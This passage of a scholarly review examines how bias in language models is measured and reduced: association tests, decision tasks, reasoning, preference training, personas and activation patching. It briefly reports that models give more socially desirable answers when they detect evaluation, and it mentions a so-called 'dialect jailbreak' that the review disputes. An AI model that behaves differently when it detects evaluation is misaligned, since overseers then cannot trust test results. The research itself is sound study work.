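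Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision task mirrors the association test, which may make it less realistic. They add that bias tests will predict decisions better the more closely they resemble those decisions. That is probably right, but it weakens the case for testing associations, because an auditor who already knows what kind of decision a model will make can test that decision directly. Bai and colleagues recommend the association test as a first indicator of a problem, since nobody can list every decision a model might make. This more modest use fits the evidence better.

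Bias in OpenAI's word embeddings also predicted GPT-4's decisions, but less well than GPT-4's word pairings did. But these embeddings come from a separate model, because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to GPT-4's own embeddings.

### Judging one person at a time

In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about only one person at a time, for example whether Ben should lead a workshop on home life. GPT-4 said yes 69% of the time for Ben and 100% for Julia. For a career workshop, it said yes 100% of the time for Ben and 94% for Julia, although it tended to give that workshop to the man when it had to choose between a man and a woman.

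Bias was weaker overall in these separate judgments, but still present. On the racism topic, GPT-4 agreed to give the negative option to a Black person 62% of the time and to a White person 13% of the time.

The format explains some of the drop. GPT-4 answered yes to most requests, and if it approves nearly everyone, its approval rates can't differ much between groups. When only one person can have the workshop, even a slight preference can decide the outcome. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training, because it uses comparisons, may also have amplified bias in comparative judgments. This explanation seems less likely, because raters compare two answers to a request, not two people within an answer.

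The difference matters for how people use these models. A lender that approves every qualified applicant judges each one separately, but an employer with one vacancy has to compare applicants and can learn little from a benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

The models in the original study date from 2023 and 2024. Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and found very little improvement. Apsel and Jones repeated the association test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 topics that had shown consistent bias in the original study. They tested each model family with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

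| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four model families still had substantial bias. Reasoning reduced it sharply for OpenAI and Claude but made almost no difference for Gemini and Llama. The Claude result is better evidence of the effect of reasoning than the OpenAI one, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model but had to compare two different OpenAI models.

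Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that people associate with good or bad things, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. They suggest that it brings in values that models learned about social groups during training.

The lower scores may mean that the models are less biased when they reason, or only that they do better on this particular test. Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to detect that pairing "black" with "guilty" looks bad, but the model might not detect anything similar when it compares two résumés. Apsel and Jones accept both possibilities and call for research on how the scores relate to outcomes in real applications.

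### Transgender patients

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, pair positive and negative words with "transgender" or "cisgender" (not transgender) in English and Spanish. When asked directly, every model answered that it was not appropriate to attribute good traits to cisgender people and bad ones to transgender people. In the association test, most of them still paired positive words with "cisgender" and negative words with "transgender", with consistent bias on appearance, risk and truthfulness.

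Hirsch and colleagues then had the models choose which of two patients should get a medical appointment first. The profiles contained only a name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. The OpenAI and Gemini models prioritized transgender patients for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models prioritized cisgender patients for gynecology and breast care.

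The models seem to have relied on specific beliefs about who needs which service rather than applying negative associations directly, which would have put transgender patients at a disadvantage in every department. GPT-4o, for example, explained one choice by saying that a cisgender woman matched the typical patient of a gynecology clinic. In this explanation, how common a type of patient is serves as a measure of urgency, although a transgender man may need the same care. The association scores could not have predicted which way each decision would go.

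The gaps shrank but did not disappear when Hirsch and colleagues added equally urgent symptoms to both profiles. Asking for an explanation often reduced the preference for cisgender patients in gynecology but did not reduce the preference for transgender patients in mental health care.

### Other languages

In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) translated the association test and part of BBQ to compare GPT-4's bias in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. Age had the lowest bias of any topic on BBQ but the highest in the association test, where it scored above 0.75 in every language. English had fairly low bias on BBQ but high bias in the association test. In French, the association scores for gender and religion were below 0.1.

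The ranking of topics on BBQ may not be reliable, because Liang and Mahmoud used only the first 100 questions on each topic. They also machine-translated the word lists. A translated word can have a different range of meanings or a grammatical gender, so a lower score in French might reflect the translation rather than a fairer model.

A more careful study, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using words from the language it tests. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento. Seven models assigned each of 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background.

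All seven models linked Straattaal to the name that suggested a migration background. The average score was 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.80 for GPT-5.1, but only 0.05 for Qwen3-30B. Scores rose when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic categories. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a German study by Bui and colleagues that found a similar increase when prompts named a dialect. In that study, models associated dialect speakers with traits such as carelessness, and these associations affected simulated hiring decisions.

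These models also showed the association when asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 rated the two varieties about 50 points apart on ethnicity. Across models and prompts, direct ratings and association scores correlated at 0.58. A gap between explicit and implicit results is therefore not inevitable, and may appear mainly on topics where developers have trained models to be careful.

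### Knowing a stereotype or acting on it?

The association test gives a model two names and a list of words, with no other information to guide its choices. A model responding helpfully may treat this as a request to match the words to the names by stereotype. A person could do the same while rejecting the stereotype. A high score may therefore show only that a model has learned what people associate with women, not that it would use those associations against anyone.

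*Could you be wrong* (2025) provides a little evidence for this reading. It describes giving ChatGPT a prompt from the original study, with the names Sara and John, and then asking whether its answer could be wrong. The reply suggested that ChatGPT had understood the original prompt as a request for stereotypical answers. This is only one conversation, and a model's account of its earlier answer may be inaccurate.

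BBQ, one of the benchmarks GPT-4 passed, let it answer that it didn't have enough information. The association test has no such option and requires the model to write only the pairs. Some of the contrast between the two results may come from this difference rather than from one test being explicit and the other implicit. A fairer comparison would let the model decline in both tests or in neither.

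To address the worry that a model merely describes the world as it is, Bai and colleagues wrote decision prompts about what people should do, such as who should lead a workshop, rather than what they usually do. This makes the decision test better evidence of a disposition than the association test. But the model has to choose between people when the prompts give little information about them beyond their group. The strongest evidence would come from cases where the better-qualified person is not the one the stereotype favors.

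Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because a model needs some knowledge of stereotypes to detect them. By their reasoning, a high score is a reason to investigate further but does not prove a fault.

### Words with more than one meaning

"Black" and "white" are colors as well as racial labels. English speakers describe bad moods and days as black and harmless lies as white. A model could pair "black" with "tragic" because of these uses, without any reference to people. The same applies to "dark" and "light", which produced the highest average score in the original study.

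The results for names suggest that this ambiguity matters. If the score of 0.71 for "black" and "white" came entirely from attitudes toward Black people, African American surnames should have produced some bias too, but their score was about zero. But surnames are a weak signal of race (many White Americans are also named Johnson), so the null result doesn't prove that the color meanings explain everything. The guilt word lists are also harder to explain by color, since "acquitted" has no obvious link to whiteness.

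Apsel and Jones found a related pattern when they switched reasoning on. It barely changed the scores for skin tone and body weight, whose labels ("dark", "light", "fat" and "thin") often describe things other than people. Age labels could have the same problem, since food and buildings can also be "old". Reasoning had its largest effect on race and guilt, where the harmful stereotype is easier to recognize. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) links the race results to alignment making models less aware of race, an explanation that concerns the models' internals.

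An auditor can largely avoid the problem by using labels that refer only to people, such as "Black people" or distinctive first names. "Transgender" has no such second meaning, so this objection does not apply to the results of Hirsch and colleagues.

### A test without a clock

The Word Association Test records which word a model chooses, and the model has the entire list available when it answers. The test has no equivalent of the response times used to calculate a person's IAT score.

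*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) argues that such prompts still resemble human testing more closely than embeddings do, because they measure what a model produces. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that a person who took the test would have to report each choice openly. They suggest that "indirect" may describe the test better than "implicit", since "indirect" refers to how a researcher obtains the answers, while "implicit" in psychology refers to automatic processing.

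Bai and colleagues similarly advise against comparing their scores directly with IAT scores, and say that an indirect measure implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states. But they make this comparison themselves when they write that GPT-4's associations are more extreme than people's. A person who pairs every unpleasant word with "black" on paper would also get the maximum score, whatever their response times.

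The test can still be useful without measuring response times, because an auditor wants to know whether a model's output follows a stereotype and doesn't need to know whether the process that produced it was automatic.

### Associations, self-reports and behavior

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk* (Andric, 2025) compares an association test with self-reports and behavior. It studies altruism instead of prejudice in 24 models from nine providers. The models first sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest". They then made 17 forced choices between a selfish and an altruistic option, such as whether a friend should keep $100 or donate it. Finally, they rated their own altruism on a questionnaire.

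The average association score was 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, with a range from 48% to 85%. Association scores correlated with these choices at only 0.22 and self-ratings at a somewhat higher 0.36, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

With 24 models, the study could not rule out a moderate correlation between associations and choices (95% interval −0.19 to 0.57). Also, 42% of the models scored above 0.9 on the association test, which left little variation in scores for predicting choices. An earlier pilot had found a correlation of −0.63, but it included only eight models, and estimates from such small samples are unstable.

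The association test in this study was also unusually easy. "Selfish" means putting one's own interests first, so sorting it under "self-interest" shows only that a model has learned the word's meaning. By contrast, nothing in the meanings of "women" and "weddings" requires a model to link them. Andric accepts that the scores measure explicit associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes.

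The models' self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, about 12 percentage points above their rate of altruistic choices. Andric calls this overconfidence, but a 77.5% rating on a questionnaire is not a prediction of being altruistic in 77.5% of these particular choices. In many of the scenarios, the models were also advising a friend, so their choices required no sacrifice from them.

The study tests whether models with stronger associations behave differently from models with weaker ones, while Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's decisions follow its own word pairings from one prompt to the next. Both results could be true, because an association score might help predict GPT-4's next answer in the same conversation and still be a poor way to choose the fairer of two models.

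## Whether debiasing changes implicit associations

The indirect tests found stereotypes in models that developers had already trained against prejudice. Most of those results can't show whether this training greatly weakened the associations or left them unchanged, because the researchers had no version of the same model without it for comparison. To find out, researchers have to give one model the same test with and without a particular intervention.

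### Preference training in two small models

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Explicit vs. Implicit*. They started with the base versions of two small Meta models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They then trained both on a public Anthropic dataset of human choices between more and less harmful answers. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model and minimizes

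$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer to request *x* that people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Minimizing the formula makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Nothing in it refers to social groups, so the training weakens a stereotype only if the stereotype affects which answers people reject, or if a change learned elsewhere happens to carry over.

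To measure implicit bias, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to fill two blanks in a sentence, such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family", with words from a shuffled list of ten, five from each group. A response counted as stereotyped only if both blanks followed the stereotype. To measure explicit bias, the researchers filled in the blanks with the stereotyped groups and asked the model how much it agreed, on a five-point scale. "Agree" and "strongly agree" counted as stereotyped. Each score is the share of stereotyped responses, from 0 to 1.

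The researchers tested the models after every 100 training steps. Explicit bias approached zero after about 300 steps, or roughly 9,600 pairs of answers. According to the January 2025 version of *Explicit vs. Implicit*, implicit bias stayed around 0.2 in both models throughout training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that preference training suppresses explicit bias but has little effect on implicit bias.

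The explicit result is convincing, but the implicit one is weaker because a score of 0.2 is no higher than chance. A model that picks two different words at random would score 0.28 (a 5/10 chance of filling the first blank with the stereotyped group, then a 5/9 chance of filling the second), and one that can pick the same word twice would score 0.25. The two small models may have had no measurable stereotype for training to remove, unless many of their answers were unusable and lowered their scores.

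Larger models do show stereotypes on this test. Zhao and colleagues also tested six chat models, which scored between 0.73 and 1.00 on gender and occupations. The results for race are less clear. All six models scored between 0.27 and 0.46, below the 0.5 that a model would score if it always chose one name from each group and ordered them at random.

Zhao and colleagues also report figures for a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, before and after tuning, but they don't compare them. In their analysis of model size, the base version scored 0.03 for explicit bias and about 0.72 for implicit bias. In their main results, the instruction-tuned version averaged 0.21 and 0.68 across the six topics. If the figures are comparable, tuning left implicit bias almost unchanged and increased explicit bias. A base model may rarely answer "agree" simply because it handles rating scales badly, so the increase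 could come from the format.

Evidence that preference training leaves associations intact therefore has to come from models that had clear associations before it. One candidate is Llama 3 70B. *Aligned but Blind* reports that alignment strengthened the model's link between "black" and negative words.

### Seven tasks for the same groups

If training teaches a model to avoid stereotypes only where they are obvious, it should behave differently when the task changes. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Redirected, Not Removed* with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and political party. The seven models, all from 2025 and 2026, included GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1.

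One example concerns Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranked Hindu caste group, and Chamars, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. A model refused to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar to lead a temple committee, but when it had to complete "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred", it chose "Brahmin".

The stereotype score in this study is the number of stereotyped responses divided by the number of prompts the model answered. These are the unweighted averages of the seven models' published scores:

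| Task | Classed as | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a person for a role or resource | Explicit | 0.99 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Judging which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.82 |
| Writing a short comparison | Semi-explicit | 0.61 | 0.32 to 0.98 |
| Completing a sentence | Implicit | 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Filling in a blank | Implicit | 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
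| Choosing how a story continues | Implicit | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Assigning two people to roles | Implicit | 0.63 | 0.07 to 0.98 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when it judged plausibility and 0.87 when it completed sentences, so results from either task alone would be misleading.

The results do not support the paper's broader claim that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Four of the seven models had a higher average on the explicit tasks. When models answered the task that most obviously looks like a bias test, choosing a person for a role, almost all their answers were stereotyped. In the paper's most prominent example, GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on this task and 0.57 on sentence completion, the opposite of the claimed pattern.

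Kumar and colleagues attribute this pattern to refusals, which their score leaves out. A model that refused 99 prompts and gave one stereotyped answer would score 1.00. GPT-5.4-mini gave a usable answer to only 1,227 of the 2,478 prompts about roles and resources, compared with 3,695 of 3,767 sentence completions. It gave stereotyped responses to about 50% of all prompts in the first task and 56% in the second. Most of the gap between its scores of 1.00 and 0.57 therefore comes from the excluded prompts.

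The prompts also differ. The fill-in-the-blank task calls for the "most contextually logical" group, and the role-assignment task instructs the model to decide "based on common societal perceptions". A stereotyped answer to such a prompt may only reflect the model's knowledge of the stereotype. Despite the role-assignment instruction, GPT-5.4-mini gave the lower-status role to the marginalized person only 7% of the time, which is far from both the stereotype and an even-handed assignment.

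GPT-5.4-mini's low scores may also be partly due to it grading its own answers favorably. The researchers used it to grade three of the tasks (sentence completion, the short comparisons and role assignment). It had the lowest stereotype score of all seven models on each of these, but on none of the four tasks scored by fixed rules. Its grades agreed well with human labels in a sample of 150 responses, but that sample is too small to rule out favorable self-grading.

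Training's effect is clearest in the refusals. On the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6% of prompts that linked a racial group to a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. The models still answered most prompts of both kinds, and when they did, they almost always followed the stereotype. The gap in refusals resembles the pattern in sentences about "us" and "them", where hostility fell more than solidarity did. Developers seem to have trained models to avoid insulting a disadvantaged group more than to avoid praising an advantaged one.

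Race and religion had the lowest stereotype scores overall, at 0.61 and 0.58, while political party, social class and caste had the highest, at 0.84, 0.76 and 0.73. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have concentrated on the biases that existing benchmarks cover. The scores only loosely follow benchmark coverage, since gender has eight benchmarks and geography has one, but both scored 0.65. They acknowledge that Western-centered training data could also explain the differences.

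Kumar and colleagues did not compare any model before and after safety training. They treat the two Grok models as less aligned, but Grok also differs from the other models in its training data and design. Their results show differences between tasks, not the change over time that their title describes.

### Dialect and stated identity

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) made prominent the idea that training hides racial bias without removing it. Their paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, reported that models show prejudice against speakers of African American English. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but made negative judgments when only a person's dialect suggested their race. The gap was especially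 large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

This is a better test of hidden bias than most word-association tasks, because dialect signals race without a racial label that safety training could have taught the model to handle carefully. But newer models also differ from older ones in size and training data, so comparing generations can't show how much of the gap comes from human feedback. The models tested are also several generations old.

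Preference training could introduce a bias against a dialect. Haq and Saldías cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models often rate texts in African American Language lower than comparable texts closer to White mainstream English. A chatbot trained to maximize these ratings would learn to avoid the dialect, even if its developers didn't intend that.

Haq and Saldías then ran their own comparison on two newer open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. Each model completed 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion or politics. In some prompts, the user stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the request for help was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A control prompt used standard English and stated no identity.

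Haq and Saldías measured refusals only in Gemma, because Qwen never refused. Stating a Black identity rather than a White one raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Refusals nearly disappeared with the dialect prompts, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak".

Their counts suggest a simpler explanation. Stating *any* identity increased refusals, and stating a Black identity increased them most. Nearly 98% of the refusals were "soft", such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit. Prompts with a Black identity produced 630 soft refusals, and those with a White or Singaporean identity together produced 848. The control, an ordinary request, produced 95. African American English produced 116, so it did not reduce refusals. Only Singlish, with 16, had fewer than the control.

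The researchers also used a classifier to score how negatively each completion portrayed its subject, relative to the Wikipedia text its opening came from. Completions were slightly less negative for users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity than for those who stated a White one, and slightly more negative for dialect users than for the standard English control. These differences ranged from 0.005 to 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a user would be unlikely to notice them.

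This experiment supports the narrow point that a model can react differently to a stated identity than to a dialect. It doesn't test the main finding of Hofmann and colleagues, who studied how models judge a speaker. Haq and Saldías studied the answers models give a speaker on topics unrelated to that speaker, and their dialect prompts were short artificial sentences.

### Training toward neutral judgments

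General preference training targets many kinds of harm at once. Prama and colleagues designed Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization (ION) to target only one bias, the gap between "We are" and "They are" sentences, and measured that gap before and after training.

To create the training data, the researchers had a model write sentences about "us" and "them". It wrote some with no political role, some as a conservative and some as a liberal. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences for bias, and the researchers kept those that scored above a threshold. GPT-4.1 then wrote a moral judgment of each sentence, and a further prompt produced a more balanced version of that judgment. The final dataset had 3,000 sentences.

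The training has two steps. Instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to each sentence with the balanced judgment. DPO then uses the balanced judgment as the preferred answer and the original one as the rejected answer. Prama and colleagues tested each step alone as well as both together, and also tried showing the untrained model up to three examples in the prompt. For Llama-7B with no political role, GPT-4.1 gave these average bias scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

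| Version of Llama-7B | "We are" sentences | "They are" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Instruction tuning | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Both (ION) | 22.6 | 18.4 |

The full method also reduced both scores by more than half in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. The reductions were still large when the models played conservatives or liberals, although the final scores were somewhat higher. Because each model was compared with itself, this is good evidence that the training changed how the models write.

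The evidence about hostility is weaker. GPT-4.1 selected the training sentences, wrote the judgments and graded the results, and it had earlier given the maximum hostility score to a sentence praising evidence-based policy. Scores from a separate dictionary of word happiness offer some support. Prama and colleagues report that the difference between the two kinds of sentence fell from 0.47 to 0.05 on a nine-point scale. But they report the same 0.47 in their analysis of five larger models that never received the training, so the before and after figures may come from different models.

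The subject matter also seems to have changed. After training, words such as "family-owned", "services" and "announce" were typical of "We are" sentences. Text that resembles company announcements gives less occasion for hostility, but the model may not have become more even-handed about political opponents.

ION, like the filtering of partisan tweets, uses training material very close to what the test measures. Prama and colleagues report no word-association test and no test of the model's decisions about people, so ION's effect on implicit associations is unknown.

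*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) provides more direct evidence that targeted training can shift associations. It describes training a model to give up stereotyped preferences. One of its tests, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that reverses the stereotype, and 50% means no overall preference. The training reduced this score by 12 to 16 percentage points in four models, to around 50%. The improvement carried over to a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, without further training. Kumar and colleagues class StereoSet as an implicit task because the model never has to say whether it agrees with a stereotype, so training can reduce implicit bias in this sense. However, a balanced score does not show how the model would choose between two job applicants.

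### Instructions and personas

Many users can't retrain a model, but they can change its instructions. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether giving a model a kinder personality also makes it fairer. They instructed GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2 to be high or low in traits such as agreeableness and honesty.

The models' answers to a personality questionnaire changed as instructed, and so did the tone of their writing. To separate tone from fairness, Feng and colleagues measured the average difference in sentiment between groups. If a persona raises the sentiment of sentences about one group from 0.2 to 0.5, and about another from 0.4 to 0.7, the model sounds kinder to both, but the second group keeps its 0.2 advantage. The personas did not consistently reduce these differences.

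Personas also failed to reduce bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions. With no persona, GPT-4o-mini had no measured bias on gender, race or sexual orientation, but scored 70 out of 100 on physical appearance and 46.7 on social class. Across the models, personas left such scores high or raised them.

On the Word Association Test, the models started close to the maximum score and the personas barely changed it. Feng and colleagues conclude that prompts affect a model's output without changing its underlying associations. The test can't establish this because it records only which word the model chooses. If a persona reduced the probability of a stereotyped pairing from 99% to 70%, a model that always gives its most likely answer would produce the same pairings as before. The experiment also provides little evidence about instructions that address bias directly, because being agreeable is different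 from being fair.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares several instructions meant to reduce bias. When asked to explain possible stereotypes before answering, one model had a bias score of about 9% and another had 31%. With a prompt against stereotyping, the first scored 29% and the second 15%. Neither instruction removed the bias, and which one worked better depended on the model.

Developers can also try to reduce bias while a model is responding. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens. It cut a stereotype measure by up to 70% across four multiple-choice benchmarks, but it has not been tested on free-form writing.

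### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning reduced bias on the Word Association Test more than the personas did, at least in some models. Apsel and Jones found that scores were much lower with reasoning in the Claude and OpenAI models, but not in Gemini or Llama.

Across all four model families, reasoning significantly reduced bias on ten of the fifteen topics. The link between race and guilt weakened the most, followed by the link between gender and careers.

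Llama's result may be partly due to the method. Llama has no built-in reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones told it to reason step by step. That difference can't explain Gemini's result, because they could turn Gemini's reasoning mode on and off, as they did with Claude's. Apsel and Jones suggest that companies may have trained their models' values in different ways.

Claude's score fell when reasoning was switched on, but this did not retrain the model, so the associations it had learned were still available. A model can therefore give much less biased answers without losing the association. For someone using the model to rank applicants, that may be all that matters, provided the effect carries over to ranking and reasoning stays on.

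Apsel and Jones consider two ways this could happen. Reasoning might bring egalitarian values into the answer from the start, or the model might first arrive at a stereotyped answer and then reject it. They propose examining the models' written reasoning to tell which occurs, although it doesn't always reliably show how a model reached its answer. They also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on some explicit tests, so it can't be treated as a general remedy.

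### What the comparisons can establish

Training can change a model even if a stereotype survives in one task. Preference training in the small Llama models nearly eliminated agreement with prejudiced statements, which matters to anyone who asks the model about a group. The training may also have weakened associations in ways that forced choices don't reveal. Zhao and colleagues set their models to always select the most likely token, so a preference could have become much weaker without changing any answers. Measuring the probability of each choice would be more informative, where those probabilities are available.

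A lower bias score does not show that training removed a stereotype, either. Refusals can lower the score if researchers count them as unbiased, or raise it if researchers exclude them, as Kumar and colleagues did. The score may also fall because the model recognizes the test. Salecha and colleagues, cited by Feng and colleagues, found that models give more socially desirable answers to questionnaires when they detect that they are being evaluated. Word lists that pair racial groups with guilt are easy to recognize, and reasoning helped most on that topic.

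The interventions differ in what they changed and in what remains untested:

| Intervention | What changed | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| General preference training (Zhao and colleagues) | Agreement with stereotyped statements | Whether it weakens associations that start above chance |
| ION (Prama and colleagues) | Tone of sentences about "us" and "them" | Word associations and decisions about people |
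| Unlearning | Preference for stereotyped sentences | Choices between real candidates |
| Personas (Feng and colleagues) | Self-descriptions and tone | Direct instructions to treat groups equally |
| Reasoning (Apsel and Jones) | Word pairings in the Claude and OpenAI models | Decisions about people |

None of these studies measured both associations and decisions about people in the same model before and after an intervention. They therefore don't show whether reducing a model's association score makes its decisions fairer, or whether its decisions can become fair while the score stays high.

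## What happens inside the models

A test of a model's output can't show whether training weakened an association or only kept it from affecting the answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for the association inside the model, and can alter what they find to see whether the answer changes.

### Activations and patching

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but every prompt produces new intermediate numbers, called activations. The model keeps a long vector for each token, and each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and MLP blocks process each token separately. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the probability of each possible next token.

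Two prompts can produce different activations without the difference affecting the answer. Activation patching tests whether it does. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the method as three runs. The first uses the original prompt, such as "We are so", and the second uses a changed one, such as "They are so". In the third, the researchers run the original prompt again but replace one activation with its counterpart from the second run. The effect of that activation is

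$$S = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

where *x* is the original prompt, *x′* is the changed one, *M* is the activation and *Y* is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a positive word. A large effect means that the answer depends on the activation. Researchers can also do the reverse and put an original activation into the changed run, which tests whether it is enough to restore the original answer.

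Steering is a related method that adds a vector to the model's activations. The vector is often the average difference between the activations for two kinds of prompts, multiplied by a number to strengthen the effect.

### An early warning from word embeddings

The concern that debiasing hides bias predates chatbots. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both measured a word's bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One method set this measure to zero for words such as "nurse" that are not gendered by definition. The other concentrated gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

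After debiasing, the words kept most of their old neighbors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg used an algorithm to split the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters, which matched the words' original gender leanings 92.5% of the time for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original gender leanings of 4,000 others with 88.88% and 96.53% accuracy, respectively. Guessing would give 50% in both tests.

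The methods had removed bias according to the chosen measure but left most of the underlying structure. The experiment did not test whether a later system would use that structure, although Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could. These embeddings also give a word like "black" the same vector in every sentence, whether it refers to a color or a racial group, while a chatbot's activations for the word depend on the context.

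### Alignment and two ambiguous words

*Aligned but Blind* compares the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which differ only in their post-training. The implicit prompts were a small variant of the Word Association Test. Each gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. The matching explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with such a pairing. The 9,232 prompts covered negative words, guilt and weapons.

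Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13%, where 0% means the model rejected every stereotyped statement. It raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% means no overall preference.

Both changes may be partly due to the aligned model following instructions better. The base model's 49.6% is close to what arbitrary answers to an agree-or-disagree question would produce, and its implicit score would also move toward 50% if it understood the pairing task poorly. In that case, alignment could have exposed an existing association rather than strengthened it.

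The researchers also varied the labels. When they told the aligned model to consider black and white purely as colors, its implicit score stayed almost the same, at 93.6%. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%. A score below 50% means the model assigned the negative words to the White names more often, in this case somewhat more often.

### Race or color?

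These results suggest that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colors. To test this, the researchers turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They asked it whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, and replaced the placeholder's activation with one recorded for "black" or "white" during an association prompt. They did this with activations from every layer and averaged the changes in the probability of each answer. The race-blind score is

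$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{color}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

If the patch raises the probability of "color" by 0.12 and lowers that of "race" by 0.06, the score is 0.18. A positive score means the activation shifts the answer toward color, and a negative score means it shifts the answer toward race.

| Labels in the association prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
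| "Black" and "white", described as colors | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racial names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned 8B model, the words scored the same with and without the instruction to treat them as colors, and the two sets of results were strongly correlated across the layers (0.94). Names pushed the answer strongly toward race. This is good evidence that the model treats the words as colors in this task.

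The evidence that alignment *caused* this is weaker. The base model's scores are near zero in every row, even the one for names like DeShawn, which don't also refer to a color. The researchers take the near-zero scores to mean that the model represents both meanings about equally, but the test question may not work well on a model that has never been trained to answer questions.

The researchers also had each model describe its own activations in words. For implicit prompts, the aligned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. This supports the researchers' account, but training may have made the aligned model less likely to mention race in its descriptions, whatever its activations contained.

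### Making race salient

If overlooking race leads to the biased pairings, drawing attention to race should reduce them. The researchers recorded the activations for the two words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the association prompts. In the aligned 8B model, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The drop was largest for weapons, from 90% to 57.5%, and smallest for guilt, from 100% to 82.5%. Replacing activations worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18.

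This result shows that how the model interprets the words affects its pairings. The score is still well above 50%, so either the inserted activations only partly conveyed race or something else contributes to the bias.

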